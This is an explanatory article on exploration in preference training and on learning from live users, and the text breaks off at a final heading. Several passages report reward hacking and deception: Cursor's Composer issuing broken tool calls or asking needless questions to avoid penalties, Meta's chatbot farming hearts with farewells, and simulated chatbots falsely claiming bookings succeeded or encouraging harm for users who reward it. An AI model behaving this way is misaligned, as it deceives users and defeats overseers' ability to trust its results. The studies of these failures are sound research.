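Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, that had no preference training. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation, and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation. No people took part. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices, scored the two responses to each prompt. A Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into the probability that one response would be preferred to the other, and a random draw using that probability decided the simulated choice.

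**The policy update.** For each pair of responses Y and Y′, the learner's own reward model estimates p, the probability that a rater would prefer Y. The policy's parameters θ then move by

$$\Delta\theta = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

with the KL term added up over the tokens of the response. Leaving ε aside, a response with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3 and becomes more likely, and one with a 20% chance gets −0.3 and becomes less likely.

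The penalty is measured against $\bar\pi$, a moving average of the policy's recent parameters that the paper calls an anchor, instead of the usual fixed reference model. Because the anchor follows the policy, it mainly limits how fast the policy changes, not how far it can eventually move. Over thousands of batches, the policy could end up far from where it started.

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a version saved before the collapse or slow the learning, but both options gave worse results. They instead add a small positive number ε, the **affirmative nudge**, to every signal. The algorithm processes each pair in both orders, so the two signals would otherwise cancel out. With the nudge they sum to 2ε, so the update on balance reinforces what the model has just written. The nudge prevented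 the collapse in their tests.

To find where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, the team attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to it. Each network combines a fixed random function with a part that learns from the same choices as all the others. Where those choices provide plenty of evidence, the learned parts compensate for the random ones and the 100 predictions agree, but the predictions stay scattered where evidence is thin. The networks add well under 5% to the parameter count because they all share the main model's representation of the prompt and response.

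**The choice of pair.** For each prompt the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 networks predicts the winner of every pair, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair for which the predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{Y,\,Y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(Y \succ Y')\,\big]$$

where z runs over the networks. If all 100 put the probability at 50%, the variance is zero. The choice will be a coin toss, but the model already knows that and one more label would teach it little. If half say 10% and half say 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and the label will show which half is closer. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

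This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of offline training with 200,000. Earlier research on choosing comparisons had reported two- to fivefold reductions, on narrower sets of prompts. But the reduction of more than tenfold is relative to offline training, so only part of it comes from choosing informative pairs. The online method with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training. It also has the nudge and gives the policy extra practice on unlabeled prompts, using only the reward model's scores. The paper omits details that other researchers would need to reproduce the results.

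The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, meaning that a million choices with exploration would achieve the same win rate as a billion offline ones. Asghari and colleagues extrapolated this figure by fitting the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rate after n choices and extending both curves. A billion offline labels is 5,000 times as many as they tested, and the curve assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%. The projection is also very sensitive to the exponent b. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 choices and 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.9, the saving at a million choices would be about 340-fold.

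Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to people, because Gemini 1.5 Pro is so much larger than Gemma that its choices are far more complex than anything the small model could produce. That answers the concern that the simulated rater was too simple, but its choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the learner assumes that formula. Real raters disagree with one another, get tired, and can hold preferences that no single score describes. An algorithm that looks for pairs with uncertain outcomes may also select the ones that people judge least reliably, such as two long proofs that differ in one step. Finally, the same simulator supplied the training choices and determined the final win rates, so if the policy had learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator's choices, a form of *reward hacking*, this would have been counted as progress.

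### Optimism bonuses

The DeepMind method explores by choosing among responses that the model already gives, which doesn't help if a good response never appears among the 16. Other methods change the training objective so that the model moves towards responses it would otherwise rarely give. They apply the principle behind upper confidence bounds, which is to treat uncertain options as good until evidence shows otherwise.

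In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) make the case for deliberate exploration with an example in which there are only two possible responses and the reference model hardly ever gives the better one. They prove that ordinary online training, which compares responses the current model produces, can remain at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

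The exact solution above explains why a weak penalty is so harmful here. With β = 0.01, a reward advantage of half a point multiplies a response's odds by $e^{50}$. The ideal policy would therefore nearly always give a response with that advantage, even if the reference model produces it only once in a billion attempts. But the model can't learn that the response is better until it appears in training, and a policy still close to the reference will almost never produce it.

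#### XPO

Exploratory preference optimization, or XPO, is a small modification of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO works by solving the exact solution for the reward. A response's score is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, and that term cancels in any comparison. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model. XPO adds one term and chooses the policy that minimises

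$$w\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum_{i}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{+})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{-})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-})}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and w sets the amount of exploration. In each comparison, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model. The second sum is ordinary DPO.

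The first sum lowers the probability of the reference model's responses. This counts as optimism because, for the ideal policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals a response's reward minus V, the best value available for that prompt. Lowering the probability of these responses therefore amounts to assuming a larger V, and so that a better response exists elsewhere. The policy then samples other responses, which either turn up the better one or yield comparisons that correct the overestimate.

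Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs does not grow exponentially with 1/β. They tested it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training, with another model supplying the preferences. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 29.4% and the same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these win rates by three or four points, which is more than either gain.

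#### A scheme with a polynomial bound

Li and Yan object to the pairs that XPO compares. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a poor response with reward 0, and two better responses have rewards 8 and 10. These beat the poor response 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart by comparing each with the poor response could take tens of thousands of comparisons. If they were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be plenty. Li and Yan prove that optimism with a fixed reference model as the opponent can keep choosing such uninformative comparisons for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

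Their scheme instead compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the opponent improves along with the learner. It then fits the reward function by maximising

$$\ell(r, D_t) + w_t \max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

The term $\ell(r, D_t)$ measures how well the rewards explain the choices so far. The second term favours reward functions under which some policy would greatly improve on the current one, $\pi_t$. The next policy is the best one for the fitted rewards.

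The regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $\sqrt{T}$ when β is zero and $T^{2/3}$ when β is one. Earlier optimism methods achieved $\sqrt{T}$ for any β, but with a multiplier that could grow exponentially with the reward range divided by β. Every multiplier in Li and Yan's bound is polynomial, and they conjecture that avoiding the exponential multiplier requires a worse dependence on T. One multiplier is the number of possible responses, which is harmless for a bandit with ten arms but makes the bound useless as a practical guarantee for a language model that can write any paragraph. The analysis also leaves out prompts, and the paper reports no experiments.

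#### DEPO

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the record of past comparisons to decide where exploration is needed. Their method, DEPO, summarises each response as a list of 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. It describes a comparison by the difference ψ between the two summaries, and computes

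$$b_t = \gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V_t^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s \le t}\psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$$

The matrix $V_t$ records which kinds of difference raters have already judged. Take λ = 1 and differences of length one. A kind of difference that no rater has seen gets a bonus of $\gamma_t$, and after 99 comparisons of exactly that kind the bonus is a tenth as large. It shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, as UCB1's bonus does, but a trial of one response also reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. DEPO then adds w times the following term to the DPO objective, where y comes from the policy and y′ from the version of the model that supplies the comparison:

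$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}+b_t\right)\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO, an optimism method whose bonus does not depend on past coverage. They trained models with each method for three rounds. The first two columns below are win rates for Llama 3 models. The last three show how many programming problems a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved at the first attempt. In that model's training, the program that passed more tests counted as the preferred one.

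| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Held-out prompts | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 36.1% | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO's comparisons were also more varied. The ten most common directions of difference accounted for 59% of the variation in its data, compared with 69% for DPO. More exploration did not always improve results. The win rate on held-out prompts was 72.2% with a tenth of the standard exploration weight, 74.1% with the standard weight and 72.4% with double that weight.

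It is less clear that the record of past comparisons produces the gains. To save computation, DEPO applies its bonus to comparisons it has already collected, so $b_t$ is a fixed number for each one and can only change how heavily the exploration term counts it. At the paper's standard setting, $b_t$ is about 0.02 for a typical comparison, which changes that weight by at most 2%. The theory doesn't resolve the question either. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the performance lost to exploration is of order $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, where d is the number of features and γ is the least variation in the comparisons along any direction. They contrast this with a worst case of $d\sqrt{T}$. But they also assume that ψ has length at most one, so γ is at most 1/d, and the new expression is never smaller than the worst case.

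One of their side experiments does support Li and Yan's objection to using the reference model as the opponent. DEPO reached an average reward of 0.21 on one set of prompts when both responses came from the current policy, but only −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference model.

### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

Several theoretical results suggest that developers could do without any of these bonuses. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) showed that the KL penalty itself reduces the data a learner needs. Halving the remaining shortfall normally takes four times as much data, but with the penalty it eventually takes only twice as much, provided the reference model covers the good responses well. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved that, with an optimistic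 algorithm, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtained logarithmic growth without the optimism. Its algorithm collects a comparison between a response from the current policy and one from the reference model, fits the rewards that best explain all the choices so far, and adopts the ideal policy for those rewards as though they were correct. This method, called *greedy sampling*, uses no bonus or estimate of uncertainty, so it takes much less computation.

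The result depends on two effects of the penalty. The first is that small errors cause very little loss. An ordinary bandit algorithm that slightly misjudges two options may pick the wrong one every time. Under the penalty, a slight misjudgement shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error. The error after t comparisons is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the loss in round t is roughly proportional to $1/t$. The total loss over T rounds therefore grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows like the logarithm of T.

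The penalty also ensures that the data cover the responses the ideal policy favors. If rewards lie between zero and one, the ideal policy can make a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. With β = 1, a response that the ideal policy gives 10% of the time must already make up at least 3.7% of the reference model's output. Ordinary sampling will produce it many times without an exploration bonus.

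The same multiplier, $e^{1/\beta}$, appears in the regret bound. It is 2.7 when β is 1, but about 300 trillion when β is 0.03, the value that worked best for DEPO. The greedy result and Xie and colleagues' impossibility result are therefore compatible, because both allow ordinary sampling to become exponentially less efficient as the penalty weakens. Wu, Yang and colleagues treat β as fixed and study what happens as T grows, whereas Xie and colleagues are interested in small β, because only a weak penalty lets training change the model greatly. Both papers also make assumptions that may not hold for a real assistant, including that the model being trained is flexible enough to represent the ideal answer.

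Wu, Yang and colleagues simulated the favourable case, with β = 1 and six possible actions. Even there, the optimistic methods ended with slightly lower regret than greedy sampling, as one would expect from the theory's multiplier.

Kang improves on the greedy result by changing what counts as a mistake. In the earlier papers, a learner incurs regret until it gets the whole set of probabilities right. Kang asks only whether the reward model ranks the best response first, which is enough if a developer will use it to pick one response from several. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online training stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, and the expected regret of offline training falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows.

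This assumption requires the best response to every prompt to beat, by at least some fixed margin, every alternative the reference model could give. Kang defends it as a way to focus on differences that users can reliably notice. It is hard to accept for free text, because almost any good answer has a paraphrase that is just as good. "Best" also means the best response within the base model's range, so the theorem doesn't cover behaviour that the base model lacks.

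The practical evidence fits the idea that the value of deliberate exploration depends on how often the starting model already produces a good response. On ordinary chat prompts, a few samples usually include one. The bonuses add only a point or two on held-out prompts, even though the penalties in use are far too weak for the greedy guarantee to apply.

Hard problems are different. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, trained models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and gave a bonus for responses whose internal representations differed from those of others in the same batch. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a model more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed within a few hundred, because the model concentrated on approaches that already worked and lost the rest. The bonus prevented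 this loss. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model trained with the bonus succeeded as often within 80 attempts as one trained without it did within 256. However, a machine can check these answers with almost no effort, so even a thousand failed attempts at a problem do no harm.

Human feedback is more expensive, and most of these results leave out part of the burden on the people who give it. Asghari and colleagues count labels, and Kang's regret excludes the responses that people read during data collection. This omission is reasonable when the readers are paid raters who expect to see some bad responses, but much less so when they are users who came to the assistant for help.

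## Learning from live users

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from programmers while they work. Whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts what they will do next. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its users supply far more reactions than a team of paid raters could, but they also have to put up with whatever the model tries.

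### A reward for staying silent

A bad suggestion distracts the programmer, and sometimes no suggestion can be good because nothing in the file yet shows what the programmer intends. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor taught its Tab model when to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate filter for this. The filter scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the editor showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that programmers would reject.

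Their worked example sets the bar at a 25% chance of acceptance. The model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of +0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model scores better by making no suggestion in the second case. For any other threshold τ, the reward is 1 − τ for an acceptance and −τ for a rejection. A threshold of 25% implies that one useful edit makes up for three unwanted ones, and Cursor makes that judgement on behalf of all its users. The reward it uses in practice is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size and the model's ability to jump to other places in the code.

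The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from fewer interruptions. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rate, but *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports about 30% for the cloud-based completion tool of JetBrains, another maker of code editors. If Cursor's old model had the same rate, the change would cut unaccepted suggestions from 70 to about 49 for every 100 that the old model showed.

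### Why new versions go out every two hours

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method, which lets the model behave somewhat randomly, observes the rewards, and makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The calculation relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient on the right is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely.

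The average covers actions chosen by the current policy. After one update, the reactions Cursor has collected are to the previous policy's actions, so the identity no longer holds for them. Reweighting them helps only while the two policies stay close. Cursor therefore sends each new version to users and collects fresh reactions before the next step. Rollout and collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours. For the completion models described in *Mellum* (2025), JetBrains instead used feedback from real-world scenarios for direct preference optimization, which can learn from stored comparisons.

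Tab explores through the randomness in its own choices, and the reward for silence can stop that exploration. Suppose the model shows one kind of suggestion with probability q, programmers accept it with probability p, and a single parameter θ controls q through a logistic function. The average reward is q(p − 0.25), and its gradient with respect to θ is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), which is about 25 times smaller at q = 1% than at q = 50%. If programmers come to want a kind of suggestion that the model has almost stopped making, the model will get little feedback showing the change. An upper confidence bound would eventually make the model try the suggestion again, but a plain policy gradient has no such exploration bonus.

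### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Developers usually train such agents in simulated projects. In their March 2026 account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that training on real sessions removes the error introduced by simulating that person.

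Even with fresh data, the reward signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Before each release, which can come every five hours, Cursor runs the new version through test suites that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. It then releases the new version through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no confidence intervals or sample sizes, and the first two changes are small enough that they could be noise. In the final experiment in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, the 95% interval for characters retained after five minutes extended six percentage points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect a true improvement of 2%. Faster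 responses may also have made Composer's users more patient with the same edits.

### Two ways of protecting a score

Cursor reported two cases of reward hacking in this loop, and both gave Composer a way to avoid being marked down.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. If a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.6, while a broken call avoids the penalty because the example is discarded. Each recorded failure made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, which left more probability for broken calls even though they were never directly rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken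 calls as negative examples.

The second was Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Tab's reward favors staying silent only when the chance of acceptance is below 25%, but Composer's reward never stopped favoring questions. A reward with a threshold would favor asking for some requests and editing for others. With Tab's reward values and a penalty of 0.1 per question, for example, asking would beat editing only when the edit had less than a 15% chance of success.

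A programmer may find any one of these questions reasonable, but the pattern across many requests should differ from honest deferral. An agent that asks because it doesn't know what the user wants will ask most when instructions are ambiguous, while one that protects its score will also ask when instructions are clear but the task is hard.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react badly, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw.

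Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, gives one reason to train on real sessions. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he explains that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Live sessions avoid that problem, but cheating in simulated environments can sometimes be caught. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that a later version recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover Python cache and decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, as it had caught the clarifying questions.

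*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, makes a similar case for live signals. Kuaishou's recommender had learned from a reward model, which is open to reward hacking, and the company then tried training it on users' own reactions. In one A/B comparison, watch time rose by 0.610% with direct user feedback and 0.537% with the reward model. But the feedback signals took viewing duration into account, so watch time is close to what the system was training on and would probably rise even if users were getting hooked without benefiting.

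Meta has run a more revealing test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Llama model to earn "Love" reactions, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a reward model on a million past examples to predict these reactions, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then gave users one of three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

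| Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which was too few, whereas Composer learned to ask too many. In both systems, the number of questions changed because of what the reward measured.

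Love reactions, which Meta's team was trying to increase, rose most among live users in the version with the most reward hacking. The metric therefore did not reveal the problem, and the team found it by reading transcripts. Cursor could reply that fresh reactions would have corrected a reward model trained on old ones. That might have helped with the repeated farewells, but users reacted better to this version as a whole than to the previous one. Some of that gain presumably came from its more cheerful tone, but the experiment did not separate the effect of tone from that of the farewells.

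*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulation in which a chatbot tries to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After several rounds of training on those ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip.

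They also tested whether the model would still learn to encourage harm if most users did not reward it. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If it had treated all users alike, it would have followed the majority. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

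These experiments used language models in place of users, partly because running them on people would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues built the exploitable ratings into the simulation, so their results show how such ratings affect training but not how common they are. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to win over simulated audiences. Small gains in approval came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

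Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and echo their beliefs, can begin before a model learns from user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced it through each training stage of three open model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and found that it appeared mainly in pre-training and in the stage where models imitate example answers, both of which come before preference training. Live feedback can still add to the tendency, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

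Cursor's argument therefore holds best for failures that users notice quickly and dislike. Programmers are in a better position than most users to notice failures, because they can easily tell when code doesn't run. They are less likely to notice a weakened test or a security hole, so an edit containing one may stay in the codebase for a long time and count as a success.

Microsoft's Copilot team built an offline test from programmers' past reactions. It uses equal numbers of situations in which a programmer accepted a suggestion, rejected one, or saw none. A good candidate model should make no suggestion in many of the situations that led to a rejection and in few of those that led to an acceptance. The team found that models performed better with users if the training data favoured making no edit in doubtful cases. But across 20 candidates, the team found no statistically significant correlation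 between the test's offline scores and the results with live users after correcting for multiple tests. Offline tests helped the team discard bad candidates but could not replace live trials.

### Who gives feedback

Few users give explicit feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a chat tool for developers at Google and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. The study instead used a language model to judge users' satisfaction from their next message, which was possible in about 67% of conversations. The rest ended after a single message from the user, so it was unclear whether the user was satisfied or had given up.

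Having little feedback is less of a problem than having unrepresentative feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. To correct for this, it sorts conversations by topic, measures the approval rate within each, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of the feedback.

Suppose 80% of conversations are about coding, where 90% of answers are good and 1% of users give feedback. The other 20% are about law, where 40% of answers are good and 4% of users give feedback. Each topic then supplies half of the feedback, so the raw approval rate is 65%. Weighting each topic's approval rate by its share of conversations gives the true figure, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

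The correction works only if, within each topic, the chance of giving feedback does not depend on whether the answer was good. If dissatisfied coders responded twice as often as satisfied ones, approval in that topic would appear to be 82% instead of 90%, and reweighting the topics would not reveal the error. Meta's hearts have a different bias. They cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns most from people who use it for those purposes.

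Every suggestion in a code editor gets some outcome, but most outcomes are ambiguous. In the final Copilot configuration, programmers explicitly dismissed only 1.7% of suggestions shown as faint inline text and 5.3% of those shown in other ways. If they accept around 30%, as at JetBrains, they ignore nearly all the rest, perhaps without reading them. Acceptances can be misleading too. Some Copilot users complained to Microsoft that suggestions intercepted the Tab and Enter keys, so a programmer who only wanted to indent a line may have accepted an edit. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* notes that developers often accept a suggestion first and check it later.

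### Systems that influence their judges

The approval rate is also weak evidence of whether an answer served the user well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' view of reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In one pattern, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

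In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, but they could already have rated the conversation by then. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and could seldom observe what happened afterwards. They also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer to the assistant.

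A system can also raise its ratings by influencing the person who gives them. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but the same incentive arises whenever a system's advice affects the mood or opinions of the person who will later judge it.

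*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined the extreme case, in which the reward is the change in a person's beliefs. Training on that reward alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because it rewarded honest and dishonest persuasion alike. A reward that also took account of the method, combined with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model, produced models that were better behaved and more persuasive.

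The influence of recommender systems is more gradual. People can react only to what the system shows them, and the system learns from those reactions and shows them more of the same. Over time it becomes hard to tell whether people watch something because they like it or because the system showed them nothing else. Deliberate exploration can help separate the two. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes a measurement system at Netflix that uses an exploration module to distinguish how well a title performs from how much the recommender favours it.

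### What exploration costs and earns in recommender systems

*Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes a Microsoft experiment with more than 600 people that measured how exploration immediately affects users. Each participant looked for a film on an invented streaming service that showed five recommendations. Between zero and five of these were chosen at random, a deliberately crude form of exploration meant to test the worst case. With one or two random films, participants reported no significant loss of relevance or helpfulness. With many, both fell significantly and people interacted with the recommendations much less. This also defeats the purpose of exploring, because a system learns little from recommendations that people ignore.

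A coding assistant has less room to explore than a film recommender. Four good film recommendations can make up for one odd one, but an editor usually shows a single code suggestion, and if it is poor, the programmer gets nothing useful from the interruption.

The benefits of exploration take longer to measure, and an ordinary A/B test can fail to detect them. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a study of a Google short-video platform with billions of users. If one group of users helps an obscure video find its audience, the recommender can then offer that video to the comparison group too. Both groups benefit, but only the exploring group is shown the obscure videos that fail, so exploration looks like a pure loss in the test.

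To solve this, the researchers divided the videos as well as the users. For example, one group of 5% of users might see only one 5% of the catalogue, and another group of the same size only a different 5%. The shares of users and videos should be equal because a small group of users exploring the entire catalogue would hardly change it. In the treatment group, the system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these slots after a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only the reactions it received after that. Over three months, the treatment group had 48% more videos with over 10,000 later positive reactions than the control group, and 54% more with over ten million, so exploration had found future hits as well as niche material.

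To find out whether users benefited, Su and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse, hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell by an amount that grew over time and was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos able to find an audience. They infer that a larger catalogue would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but taking familiar choices away may hurt more than adding new ones helps, and the researchers expect the benefit to level off at some point.

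They also tested a more selective way to explore. Their ranking system normally orders videos by the predicted chance that a user will finish them. The new version replaces each prediction with a random draw, made before conversion to a probability, from a normal distribution with variance

$$\sigma^2\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

Here φ is the neural network's summary of the user and the video, Σ accumulates the summaries of past examples, and σ² sets the overall amount of randomness. This is Thompson sampling, with an uncertainty term of the same form as DEPO's. New and less popular videos have more uncertain predictions, so they sometimes draw a high score and are shown to users. In a six-week test, positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. Unlike the study with random films, this one found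 a gain for users within weeks.

Such a gain may come partly from users enjoying the new material and partly from what the system learns. *PIE* (2023) separated these two effects in a four-week test on Facebook Watch. One group saw exploratory videos but the recommender did not learn from their reactions, while another saw none but had a recommender that had learned from other people's exploration. The second arrangement is appealing for users, but it still requires other people to see exploratory videos.

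In November 2026, *From Waste to Discovery* reported that the shopping platform Taobao had found a way to explore without an immediate loss of engagement. The system looks back over 30 days for products that its model scored highly for a user but that didn't fit in the feed. Adding these products to the feed raised Taobao's measure of discovery by 3.47% without reducing engagement. Adding randomly chosen products lowered engagement and did not improve discovery. The paper concludes that exploration conflicts with engagement when the system shows items whose appeal the model cannot predict well, and that the conflict is not inherent to exploration.

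That conclusion depends on what exploration is for. A shopper who sees an unfamiliar product has discovered something, but the model has learned little if it was already confident that the shopper would like the product. Taobao's method makes better use of existing knowledge, so it is closer to exploitation. It doesn't help new products that the model scores poorly for lack of data, which Google's reserved slots were meant to help.

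### Users as trial subjects

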